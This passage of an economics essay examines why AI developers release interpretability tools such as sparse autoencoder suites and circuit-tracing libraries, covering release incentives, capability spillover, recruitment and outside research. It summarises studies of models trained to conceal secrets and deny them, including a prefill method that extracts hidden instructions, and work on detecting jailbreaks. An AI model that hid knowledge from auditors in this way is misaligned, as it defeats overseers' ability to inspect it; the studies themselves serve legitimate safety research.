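In case C, nobody makes the artifact, even if society would value it at 100, because it would cost the company 10 and bring in only 6. In case B, the artifact exists and the company profits from it, but outsiders get nothing. The public sees only case A and cannot tell B from C, so a list of everything companies have released cannot show how often either occurs.

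The cost C affects whether a firm should make an artifact, but not whether it should release one it has already made. Once DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope, it could not recover the computing power by withholding the files. An expensive artifact is therefore no more generous a gift than a cheap one if the company would have made it anyway for its own use. The cost does matter if the company made the artifact in order to give it away. Suppose DeepMind valued Gemma Scope at only 5 for its own research. With L and P both at 1, the project would have made sense only if S had exceeded 7. Lieberum and colleagues described their main goal as helping outside researchers, so Gemma Scope may be closer to this situation than Anthropic's circuit-tracing library, which adapts a method Anthropic had already developed for Claude.

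The same rule covers altruism. Suppose outsiders would gain 100 from the artifact in every case, and the company counts some fraction of their gain as its own. In case C the company is only 4 short, so any fraction above 4 percent would lead it to make and release the artifact. In case B the artifact already exists, and any fraction above 6 percent would lead the company to release it. When outsiders benefit a lot, a little altruism can change the decision, so it is hard to tell a slightly altruistic company from a purely strategic one by what it releases.

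According to Harhoff and colleagues, L grows with competition between the innovator and the other users, and shrinks when the innovation fits the innovator's needs better than anyone else's. SAEs are an extreme case of such a fit, since a rival cannot use those trained on Gemma with its own model. L is also small when others would soon publish something similar. Harhoff and colleagues mention open-source programmers who see little point in hiding their code for that reason. AI companies may well think the same way about their smaller SAE suites, since the method for training SAEs is public.

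The rule gives a different result for Gemini SAEs, which would have a smaller S and a larger L because Gemini, like Claude, is closed. It therefore predicts the pattern so far, in which developers have released tools for open-weight models. But this is weak confirmation, because nobody outside the companies can observe S, L or V, and one could choose values to fit almost any pattern.

If the tools follow the models, a company's decision to open a model largely settles what it can usefully give away. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat that decision as a game. A developer chooses how open to make its model, on a scale ω from 0 to 1, and another firm then adapts the model to a particular task. With no regulation and with revenue equal to performance, the developer's payoff is

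$$U = \big(\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega)$$

Here α₀ is the model's performance when the developer finishes it, and α₁ is its performance after adaptation. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain from an open one, and c is the cost of running the model. Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.8 and c is 0.1. If the model is fully open, the other firm's best choice is to raise performance by 0.45. A weak model with α₀ = 0.1 then earns the developer 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.34, compared with about 0.04 if it is almost entirely closed. A strong model with α₀ = 2 earns 0.8 × 2.45 − 2 = −0.04 if open and about 0.8 if closed.

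Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to close their models as performance rises, even when the reputational reward for openness is high. They cite Google's practice of releasing less capable open models alongside stronger closed ones. Their model assumes the reputational reward rather than estimating it, and it concerns language models, not interpretability tools. Still, it suggests that the best open tools will tend to describe models somewhat behind the best ones, whose failures matter most.

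S includes the help that firms get back from outsiders, which may be smaller in AI than the Linux example suggests. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million software repositories on GitHub with a similar number of AI model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On Hugging Face, 98.91 percent of contributors belonged to the organisation that had published the model or to Hugging Face's own staff. Outsiders mostly adapted the models for their own purposes and discussed how to use them, whereas software users reported bugs and proposed improvements. SAE suites are trained weights too, so their users may behave the same way. But researchers who publish findings made with Gemma Scope also give something back, and counts of repository contributors don't include that.

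### Bostrom on whether openness is good for the world

The release rule describes what a company gains, which may differ from what everyone else gains. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote his 2017 paper about what everyone else gains. He describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", and a developer can be open to any degree about its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. For example, it could publish its algorithms and conceal its plans. He notes that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices.

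Bostrom's main concern is the race to build very advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. If making an advanced system safe takes another six months after the system works, a developer a year ahead of its rivals can do that work and still lead, but one a month ahead would lose its lead, possibly to someone less careful. A small lead also makes it harder to adopt safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. Openness about science and code could therefore make a dangerous outcome more likely, although Bostrom thinks the effect is weaker for work published long before such systems arrive, since the information would have spread anyway.

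Bostrom judges openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because capability gives more objective feedback. Outside researchers can correct that bias, and they may be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety, which is a public good. Bostrom adds that the argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic and safety-conscious group, since outsiders might dilute its focus. He expects most groups to believe they fit this description, whether or not they do.

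Bostrom also distinguishes a firm's choice to be open from a rule that forces the whole industry to be. A rule lowers the profit every firm expects from research and could reduce the total amount of research, while one firm's choice leaves the others' incentives mostly unchanged. He notes an exception in a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, in which free innovations can displace so much commercial innovation that growth falls. In interpretability, free SAE suites from a rich laboratory could similarly discourage start-ups from building better ones to sell. The danger seems modest while companies such as Goodfire also give SAEs away, but a company that hopes to charge for inspecting Gemma has to offer something better than Gemma Scope.

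The paper explains why society might want companies to release interpretability tools and why a safety-minded employee might argue for it, but not why a company would agree. Bostrom mentions that openness may help a project recruit, gain prestige and measure its research against outside standards, but he leaves these benefits out of his overall assessment because he is concerned with global effects. The paper also does not settle how to classify interpretability, which is a safety technique when it helps people catch a deceptive model and general AI science when it helps them build a better one.

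### Whether interpretability research spills over into capabilities

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out the actual computations inside a network and includes work on SAEs and attribution graphs. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) set out the problem and collected the opinions of several colleagues. The worry is that published findings will advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, faster than they advance alignment, the effort to make the systems act as people intend.

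Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability research could advance AI capabilities. A finding might directly suggest a more powerful design. It might inspire other researchers to find one. Or interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by letting engineers quickly check whether a model has learned what they wanted to teach it.

Hobbhahn and Chan had evidence for the second route. Two recent papers on new model designs named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers confirmed it. An induction head is a part of a model that detects when a phrase begins like an earlier one and predicts that it will continue the same way. One of the papers, published in December 2022, was on a design called H3. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation a standard model spends on attention, but slightly more than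 doubles the corresponding computation in H3. Apart from these cases, Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability had caused very few gains in capability, and most progress had come from broad insights combined with trial and error.

The record up to 2023 was therefore reassuring, but they warned against relying on it because they thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, interpretability had done little harm mainly because it did not yet work well. They recommended publishing in stages, with sensitive work going first to a few trusted people and harmless work to everyone, and they advised caution because nobody can take back work that is already online.

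Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the Gemma Scope paper, disagreed with much of the caution. He wanted a large field that included academics with no particular interest in safety, and he thought that researchers who try to trace every indirect effect of their work end up paralysed. He also thought that work that would do direct harm if published was mostly not worth doing. The researcher Stephen Casper agreed on that last point and added that many techniques make networks easier to interpret but somewhat reduce their performance, which he saw as another reason to publish them. Nate Soares preferred a large community that shares research freely among its members, keeps it from everyone else, and commits not to use it to advance capabilities.

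In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one reader argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing should speed up interpretability proportionally more, unless interpretability research is unusually useful for capabilities. Another replied that understanding how networks work is "all one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. On that view, researchers cannot know in advance which findings will help alignment more, and may find out only years later. James Payor objected to seeking prestige for the field from people who work on capabilities, because they will give the most prestige to whatever helps them.

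One commenter quoted the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who argued that people who see interpretability as a theory waiting for one big insight tend to underestimate the harm secrecy does. In 1a3orn's view, tools become good when thousands of people use them, complain, fix small faults and add options. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in return for a world in which everyone can easily look inside their models and does so.

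The releases can usefully be divided into tools, for which the case for openness is strongest, and ideas, which raise the worry. A file of SAE weights for Gemma 2 contains no new design for a language model, and Gemma's own design was already public. A new design idea would come from the papers released with such files, or from what other people discover using them. The division is imperfect, since a tool that speeds up ordinary engineering helps capabilities without any new idea.

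Later evidence suggests that the spillover is real. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models. That study included work on attention sinks, tokens that attract much of a model's attention but contribute little information. Potts concedes that much of the work was informal, unlike the highly structured analysis that dominates interpretability, but he still counts it as interpretability. How much spillover one sees therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the field. Potts cites the improvements to defend interpretability against sceptics who call it useless. He also urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, which would alarm someone who shared Payor's concerns.

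The companies' own reports also suggest that the tools' effect so far is real but modest. Alibaba and Anthropic used their tools to investigate language-switching faults, which are ordinary product problems. This work fits Hobbhahn and Chan's third route, in which tools make development faster. Neither company has reported how much time the tools saved compared with conventional debugging, and neither describes a result comparable to a new architecture. A modest effect is roughly what one would expect from a technique whose practical value is still disputed.

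In the release rule, a company's loss L includes the help its tools give to rivals, but it includes the harm to everyone else from AI advancing too quickly only if the company chooses to count it. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that usefulness for safety and usefulness for capabilities grow together, better tools will raise both V, because the company can use them to improve its own models, and L, because its rivals can do the same. An artifact could move from case C, with V at 5 and L at 1, to case B, with V at 12 and L at 8. Companies would then begin to make tools that nobody had thought worth the cost, and would stop giving them away.

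## Recruitment and the reputation of researchers

Bostrom argues that able researchers want to show outsiders their work. If he is right, a company that releases that work should be able to hire them for less and keep them more easily, and so recover part of what it spends on open research. Economists have tested parts of this argument on biologists and engineers, and recent events at DeepMind allow a rough test in AI.

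### What scientists give up in order to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once and compared each person's offers with one another. Comparing the pay of scientists who publish with that of scientists who don't is misleading, because the most able people tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

For example, suppose a strong biologist gets two offers of 100 from firms that let her publish and one of 110 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker biologist gets one offer of 70 with publishing and two of 77 without. The jobs with publishing pay 90 on average and the others pay 88, so the freedom to publish seems to come with slightly higher pay, even though each biologist would earn 10 percent more by giving it up.

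Stern found this kind of trade-off in the real offers. Employers that allowed more science tended to offer the same person less money, and the result held when he left out academic jobs. It depended on comparing offers made to the same person, as in the example.

Job offers don't show the lowest salary a scientist would have accepted, so Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists to name theirs for industrial jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. The difference between a person's answers is the extra salary that person wants for a job with less chance to publish.

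*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. The extra pay they wanted in return for giving up publishing varied a great deal. Some would have refused to give it up at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have done so for nothing. The premium was higher among candidates who cared about recognition from peers or about contributing to society, and lower among those who cared about money. It was also higher among candidates who trained at top institutions or rated their own ability highly, and these candidates cost more to hire even when the firm let them publish.

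A firm that publishes in order to hire gains nothing with the third of scientists who don't mind not publishing. It can hire the best scientists for less than they would otherwise ask, though still not cheaply. Sauermann and Roach think a firm that wants top scientists is unlikely to succeed without letting them publish, while a firm content with less able staff can keep its secrets at little cost.

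These studies predate the current market for AI researchers, and it is uncertain how well they apply to it. People who go into interpretability because they want AI to be safe presumably care about contributing to society, so employers would have to pay them more to give up publishing. But Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry to academia had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources. Large AI companies offer plenty of both. Other things besides publishing can also make up for lower pay. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, high-ability graduates at start-ups earn roughly 20 percent less than their peers at established firms, and people who join start-ups value autonomy and work on the newest technology.

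### DeepMind's publication rules

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publishing harder, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). DeepMind blocked other papers altogether, including some with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made Gemini look bad (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). Researchers also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

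If visibility matters as much as the recruitment argument supposes, DeepMind's publication rules should have made it harder to keep people. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. But nobody in Nolan's (2026) *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* mentions the publication rules. Employees attributed such departures to poaching by rivals with more cash, frustration at having fallen behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. They also complained of burnout and of Google's defence contracts. One member of the AI safety team, Alex Turner, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon.

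This is weak evidence, since Nolan spoke to only four current and former employees and the article was mainly about other problems. Researchers who minded the rules most may have left earlier without attracting attention. Still, if the rules had been a leading cause, at least one of the four would probably have mentioned them.

Nolan reports that DeepMind also gives some staff large retention and equity bonuses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some senior researchers out of rival firms for a year after they leave, while DeepMind goes on paying them. Letting researchers publish work that would not help a rival costs much less than paying a senior salary for a year of no work, which may be one reason the rules left room for interpretability. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite,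 more than eight months after the Financial Times article. SAEs for Gemma reveal little about Gemini, so a rule designed to protect Gemini would not need to block them.

Visibility can make a researcher harder to keep as well as easier to hire. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who accept lower pay because they value open science may go on accepting it, but those who publish to raise their market value may later demand more or leave. AlphaFold is a difficult case for the view that openness helps retain staff. DeepMind shared it widely, over two million researchers in 190 countries have used it, and it made its inventors famous. Jumper and two other veterans of the project, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, now work for Anthropic. They may have moved for any number of reasons, but they took with them reputations that DeepMind had helped to build.

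### Recognition as a motive for open developers

Employers that can't match the pay at large AI companies have more reason to offer recognition. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that build open language models. A developer at BAAI, a Chinese research institute, said the institute's open-source strategy helped it recruit top people who might otherwise prefer industry. A developer at SCB 10X, a Thai company, said that if a firm has only an internal model, "no one will know how good your model is." An interviewee from BigScience, a large volunteer project, said laboratories release models partly to influence opinion about who is doing the best work.

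The interviews show that some developers consciously use openness to attract staff, but not how common this is. Linåker and colleagues chose projects that were already open, so a company that chose secrecy over recognition would not be in the sample. The interviews also concern whole language models, not interpretability tools. A company seeking general fame would do better to release a model, which has millions of potential users who may never hear of an SAE. An interpretability tool reaches a small audience, but that audience includes most of the people an interpretability team would want to hire.

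### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic's fellowship ties an interpretability release directly to hiring. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time on AI safety research with Anthropic mentors, though not as employees. Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. The first cohort was to start in mid-March 2025. At the end of May, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library, which two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, had developed with Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the website version. If the fellows started on schedule, they developed the library in less than three months, no doubt partly because Anthropic had already worked out the method on Claude.

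The programme has since grown to more than 200 fellows, who now stay for four months. Anthropic says that fellows choose from projects pitched by its staff, and that over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Applicants don't need a PhD, previous work in machine learning or publications.

An employer with such loose entry requirements needs another way to find out who is good at research. It can learn from an interview whether someone can talk about research, and from four months of their work on a real project whether they can choose experiments, notice mistakes and finish. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90 people pass the interviews and 30 of them would make good researchers. If the company hired all 90, only a third of its hires would be good. If it first watched each of them work for four months, and mentors then recognised 9 out of 10 good researchers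 and misjudged 1 in 10 of the rest, it would hire 27 good researchers and 6 others, so about 82 percent of its hires would be good. A company might pay for a long trial to get that improvement. A fellowship also ends by itself, so the company doesn't have to dismiss anybody.

Anthropic is open about using the programme to recruit. In one posting, it asks for people interested in a full-time role and says that strong performance may show that a fellow would fit in, but it promises no offers. It adds that over 40 percent of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. In a 2026 posting for economics and policy fellows, Anthropic puts the share at 25 to 50 percent, and on its main programme page it says that over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company to work on safety. These figures are compatible if cohorts differ and some fellows decline offers. They all come from Anthropic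 and cover the whole programme, which also includes security, AI control and model welfare, so they don't show how many interpretability fellows stayed. It is also unclear how many of those hired would have joined Anthropic anyway.

Fellows have about $15,000 a month for computing, and those starting in autumn 2026 receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Over four months (about 17 weeks), this comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow. If 35 percent join, Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 per hire, not counting mentors' time or office space. It also gets the research of the fellows who leave and a much better idea of whom it is hiring.

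Publishing fellows' research makes Anthropic's fellowship attractive to people who may not be hired afterward. By Anthropic's own figures, most fellows don't end up working there. Someone who gives up a job or a term of graduate study for a four-month fellowship needs something to show the next employer, and secret work would be of little use. Anthropic could screen fellows without publishing their work, since mentors could judge it just as well in private.

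The fellows' work is also easy to release. They mainly use open-source models and public interfaces and aim to produce a public output, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Giving outsiders on short contracts access to Claude's weights would be a risk. Fellows who work on Gemma and Llama have little to leak, and Anthropic loses little by publishing what they make. This is another possible reason why Anthropic's public library traces other companies' models.

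Under the release rule, what Anthropic learns about a fellow belongs to V, the artifact's value for the company's own use, because Anthropic would learn it even without a release. Only the additional or better applicants who come because the work will be public belong to S, the gain from releasing. Anthropic hasn't published figures that separate the two, so a high hiring rate shows that the programme recruits well, but not that the open library is the reason.

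### What a tool adds to a paper

A paper can also build a researcher's reputation, usually at much lower cost than a trained suite. Anthropic lists subliminal learning alongside the circuit-tracing library among the fellows' best-known projects. Subliminal learning is the finding that a model can pass a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another model through number sequences unrelated to owls. It gave its discoverers visibility without a large tool for others to use. If DeepMind had wanted only to show that it employed good interpretability researchers, it could have trained SAEs for a few layers of Gemma and written a paper about them.

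Releasing a tool gives researchers users as well as readers, and a user may spend months with the software and cite its makers in every resulting publication. A member of Masakhane, an African language-technology community, told Linåker and colleagues that openness makes it easier for others to use and cite a researcher's work, which matters for academic careers. A tool can also keep its makers visible after they leave the company, as when Hanna later extended the circuit-tracing library with a researcher from Meta.

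Open tools also train potential recruits. A student who has spent a year drawing attribution graphs with Anthropic's library could start work on Anthropic's interpretability team with less instruction than one who has only read about them, and the company can look at the student's published graphs before the interview. But the skill is just as useful to Goodfire, DeepMind or a university, and the student is free to apply there instead. The benefit therefore spills over to other employers, as it does with released files, and the company that pays for the tool gets only part of it. If the company hires one in ten of the newcomers who learn on the tool, nine-tenths of the training time saved goes to other employers.

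The attention may not last either. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face which found that users flock to a model when it comes out and soon move on to newer ones, and that 1 percent of models account for 99 percent of downloads. An SAE suite is tied to one generation of a model, so it probably loses its audience when the model does. The training benefit is also doubtful in DeepMind's case, because its team had already deprioritised basic research on SAEs when it released Gemma Scope 2, and a company is unlikely to spend so much to train newcomers in a technique it is pursuing less.

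Recruitment is therefore a plausible motive for releasing papers and tools that cost little to make, but a weak one for releasing the big suites. Anthropic's library was cheap to make only because DeepMind had already paid for the transcoders it uses to trace Gemma. Two fellows could build their reputations with a few months of programming, and part of the hiring benefit from DeepMind's computing power went to Anthropic.

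## Getting outside researchers to do the work

A company hires only a few of the people who use its tools. The others work at universities or institutes, or independently, and publish results that the company can read for free. If they run experiments that its own staff would otherwise have had to run, the savings offset part of the cost of the release.

### One payer and many experimenters

Once someone has paid to train a suite of SAEs, each experiment with it is fairly cheap. A researcher runs the model on some prompts, sees which features are active, changes one and runs the model again. Lieberum and colleagues write that the cost of training limits SAE research outside industry. They contrast SAEs with older techniques such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, for example whether a prompt is harmful. Anyone with labelled examples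 can train a linear probe with roughly the compute of a laptop.

Outsiders train their own SAEs on a much smaller scale. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares Gemma Scope's SAEs with its own, some of which were trained on about 50 million tokens. DeepMind used at least 80 times as many for each of its SAEs. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how Gemma models refuse questions about biological hazards, trained one SAE on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. That SAE has 6,144 features, while Gemma Scope's smallest have 16,384 and its largest about a million. The project used Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2.

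The Gemma Scope paper also includes a list, written by Neel Nanda, of 25 open problems that DeepMind hoped outsiders would work on. Some concern practical uses, such as detecting or fixing jailbreaks, and call for comparisons with fair baselines. Others concern how models work, including how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers and what fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changes inside a model. Five involve looking for weaknesses in the technique itself, for instance by testing how well claims about the meaning of features hold up.

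Anthropic made a looser offer, inviting outside researchers to look for circuits in attribution graphs it had not analysed. The software draws a graph automatically, but a person still has to group the features, guess what the model is doing and test the guess. Graphs are therefore easy to produce in bulk but slow to understand, which makes them good material to give to other people.

### Studies that use DeepMind's suites

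At least nine studies have used DeepMind's suites, though nobody seems to keep a full count, and a citation count would include many papers that only mention them. McDougall and colleagues name three that the first suite made possible, on hallucination, secret-keeping by models, and training safer models. The other six are from 2026. Three of those use only the first suite, two use the second, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests both, along with suites for Llama and Qwen models. Researchers were still using the 2024 SAEs two years later, so interpretability tools may stay in use longer than language models do.

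Four of the six papers from 2026 are mainly about SAEs. Two of them are the papers on massive activations and natural gradient flow. Of the other two, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* looks for the meaning of features in an SAE's weights, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* checks whether feature descriptions hold across languages, scripts and rewordings. Such work helps anyone who relies on SAEs, but it serves DeepMind's stated aim of making models safer only indirectly.

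*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that aim. The researchers trained models to know something, act on it and deny knowing it. One group of models plays a word game, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" without saying it. Another gives advice suited to the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. A third follows instructions written in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and never reveals them. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret, sometimes from an exchange alone and sometimes with extra help.

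To help the auditor using SAEs, Cywiński and colleagues ranked the features active while the model answered, penalizing those active on almost all text. They gave the auditor either descriptions of the top features or the words closest to them. On ordinary prompts, this raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same information from the original model, which had not yet learned the secret, helped little or made the auditor do worse, so the SAEs were picking up something about the secret.

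The researchers got better results with a cruder method. They wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. When they asked for the secret outright, methods of this kind succeeded over 90 percent of the time with the gender and hidden-instruction models. SAEs also helped with those models, but less, because a model can refuse a direct question without activating what it knows. Almost nothing worked on the word game when the question was direct. An earlier draft had reported much better results on that game from methods that used the model's internals, but the researchers then found that their narrow training data had left artificial traces in the activations.

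DeepMind can fairly cite this study as a product of Gemma Scope, and the SAEs did work. But an auditor who reads it would try the cruder method first, because that method doesn't need access to activations.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a question very close to one on Nanda's list. He fine-tuned four copies, each on one task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. Three of the copies were trained on 2,000 examples and the last on 50. He then ran the same test texts through the original and fine-tuned models and compared their activations at three of the 26 layers.

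The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After training on logical inference, the activations at layer 22 had a similarity of 0.96 to the original ones. Chopra then passed both sets through the same SAE, which has about 262,000 features, and the similarity between the feature scores was 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the feature scores. He concludes that fine-tuning changes much more than the raw activations suggest.

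Part of the drop may come from the SAE's thresholds. If fine-tuning moves a feature's score from 3.9 to 4.1 and the threshold is 4, the SAE's output for that feature jumps from 0 to 4.1 even though the model has barely changed. The study doesn't separate such cases from large changes in what the model represents.

Chopra's other main finding is that training a model to refuse harmful requests changes earlier layers more than the other tasks do. He counts 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas no other task affected more features at layer 7 than at layer 22. But his procedure selects the ten most affected features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts reflect only three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, in a single small model. The evidence so far is only suggestive, but the finding is worth following up, and the SAEs needed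 to do so are free.

### What came back to the companies

Anthropic had said it looked forward to extensions of its library, and some appeared within about two months. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a joint report by Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and EleutherAI, an open research group. Four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder on several models. EleutherAI published software for training cross-layer transcoders on modest hardware, and a new version of Anthropic's library used memory more efficiently and supported more models. Lin runs Neuronpedia, which benefits from this activity, but the products he lists are easy to check.

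Lin writes that Anthropic's staff spent significant time teaching other groups to understand the method and implement it properly. In the release rule, this time counts toward P, the effort of preparing a release. P is likely to be larger for software that other people extend than for a file of weights. The outside work came more from other interpretability teams, two of them at companies, than from academics searching the graphs that Anthropic had not analysed.

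DeepMind also used ideas from elsewhere. One of the 25 open problems was how SAEs could handle features spread across several layers. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders are one answer, and DeepMind adopted them in Gemma Scope 2. That suite also uses Matryoshka training, which changes the training objective. McDougall and colleagues report that this fixes certain flaws in the first suite. One known flaw of SAEs is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a narrower feature has taken over.

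Outside researchers' contributions improved the tools, but it is much harder to find a case where an outsider's discovery about Gemma changed how Google trains Gemini, or where one about Llama changed Claude. The best evidence that outside research changed a company's plans is a negative result.

### The results that changed DeepMind's plans

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a practical test of SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs are ever to help with difficult jobs such as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something. They tested SAEs on recognising that a user means harm, even when the request uses a jailbreak. A slightly different version of this task is on the list of open problems, so DeepMind did not leave all of that work to outside researchers.

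Researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. SAEs had a theoretical advantage. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to do so.

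The linear probe performed best and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on new examples of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team trained the SAEs further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE also did worse, so the SAE was losing useful information, much as the single "cat" feature rebuilt (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0).

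SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team then cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets.

Smith and colleagues call these results disheartening but say that the results alone would not have made them change course. Meanwhile, three groups had published negative results on related uses of SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAE-based probes, even at spotting faulty datasets, where the SAEs had at first looked promising. The same researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their conclusions had become substantially more negative since an earlier post. The other two groups worked on making a model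 forget something and on steering its behaviour. The three groups' results and the team's own test persuaded Smith and colleagues to deprioritise fundamental SAE research and turn to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive.

DeepMind says that outside results changed how it uses its researchers' time. For a company considering a large investment in a technique, learning that it works less well than hoped can be as useful as a discovery. Outsiders are also well placed to report such results, since they have less to lose if a company's favourite method fails.

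But these outsiders worked closely with company staff. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind co-wrote the probing study. They also advised the study of secrets, whose main advisers were Arthur Conmy, another member of the Gemma Scope team, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Its first author, Bartosz Cywiński, was based in Warsaw and did the work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. According to Lin's announcement, a later round with Nanda offers a stipend and help with housing. The company contributes tools and a few hours of a senior researcher's time, and the programme pays for the junior researcher's months of work. This labour may be cheaper and better directed than what an open release attracts by itself.

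### What happened when engineered mice became easier to get

Two dozen papers wouldn't show how much research a release causes, because some of that research would have happened anyway with other tools. A cleaner test comes from biology, where DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice: Onco mice, which are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch off a gene in one tissue. Academic users had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit how they shared mice with colleagues, and give the company a share of any commercial product. Few institutions agreed to these terms. A laboratory could make its own mice instead, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

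In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds medical research, persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academics. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009, a draft of a paper published in 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment, tracking citations to 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse. Of these articles, 130 concerned Onco or Cre-lox mice. Most of the others concerned knock-out mice, which the University of Utah had also patented but always let people use.

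The comparison divides the growth in citations to DuPont articles by the growth in citations to knock-out articles. Suppose that citations to the average knock-out article rise from 20 to 24 a year, a factor of 1.2, while citations to the average DuPont article rise from 10 to 15.6, a factor of 1.56. The estimated effect of the agreement is then 1.56 divided by 1.2, or a rise of 30 percent. The citation counts here are invented, but Murray and colleagues did find a 30 percent rise. They also checked that citations to the two groups had followed similar trends before the agreements.

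| Group of citations | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years after a two-year adjustment period | +22% |
| Later years | +43% |
| From senior authors new to that mouse | +38% |
| From senior authors who had already cited it | +13%, not statistically significant |
| From institutions new to that mouse | +27% |

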